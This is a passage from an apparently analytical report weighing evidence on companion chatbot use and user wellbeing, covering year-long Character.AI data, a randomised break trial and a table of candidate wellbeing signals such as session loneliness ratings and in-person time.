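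People who used the chatbot heavily at the start tended to keep using it heavily, and those who were still heavy users reported lower wellbeing. They also spent less time with other people in person, which largely accounted for the link. Early heavy use did not directly predict lower wellbeing at the end, and its indirect associations with wellbeing were tiny, at −0.02 to −0.03. Someone one standard deviation above average in early use would be expected to score about a fortieth of a standard deviation lower on wellbeing a year later.

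The direction of the last step is also uncertain, because the researchers measured later use, time with people and later wellbeing in the same survey. A person whose wellbeing had already fallen might have stopped going out and turned to the chatbot. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, and people who had recovered or got much worse may have been the least likely to answer. The scoping review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* is about right to treat displacement of human contact as documented for some users, but not yet measured as a causal effect on the population.

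Of the 439 people, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. The odds of still using it after a year nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in how intensively people had used it at the start. Among those who kept up the habit, wellbeing was, if anything, slightly lower. This counts against the hope of Agarwal and colleagues that long-term return visits correlate with utility, at least for companion chatbots, though the associations are too weak to be strong evidence.

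### Signals that could serve as anchors

An anchor needs a link to wellbeing that the analyst can defend, and the evidence supports different links for different standards and periods.

| Signal | What it could anchor | For whom and how long |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes, messages or return visits | Nothing yet; messages may hint at relief during a short session | No group in which the link is reliable |
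| Loneliness rated before and after a session | Felt experience | Adults in general, for that session |
| Saying that the chatbot is likeable or helps one's relationships | Appeal, but not social health | Replika users over three weeks |
| Time spent with people in person | Lasting connection | Groups of ChatGPT or Character.AI users, over two weeks to a year |
| Loneliness compared with a random group that takes a break | Felt experience over weeks | Existing users who are willing to stop, for about a month |

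Before-and-after ratings have the best experimental support, since several randomised comparisons agree. Ruth's 6 points illustrate why the analyst should not rely on these ratings beyond the evening they cover.

Time with other people is the most promising signal for lasting connection. It rose when Zhao and colleagues took AI away, and the people who socialised more after one week accounted for part of the later fall in loneliness. But it is a weak guide to any one person's wellbeing. In the year-long Character.AI study, people one standard deviation above average in time with others were only about 0.15 standard deviations above average in wellbeing. A company could use time with others to compare two versions of a chatbot across thousands of users, but an analyst couldn't tell from it alone whether Ruth is doing well.

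What a person uses the chatbot for is also worth recording, though it isn't an anchor. Relying on it for companionship, confiding in it heavily and having few close contacts are each reasons to ask someone how they are. They don't show that the chatbot is causing a problem, and taking it away from someone with few friends could remove her only source of relief.

Considered preference is the standard with the least evidence behind it. The closest thing to a test is what people do after a period without the chatbot. Two weeks after the break in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who had stopped for longer reported using AI considerably less than the control group did (0.43 standard deviations). They may have discovered that they preferred using it less. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time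 spent. Either the records were too noisy to show the change, or people had reported the habits they wanted to have.
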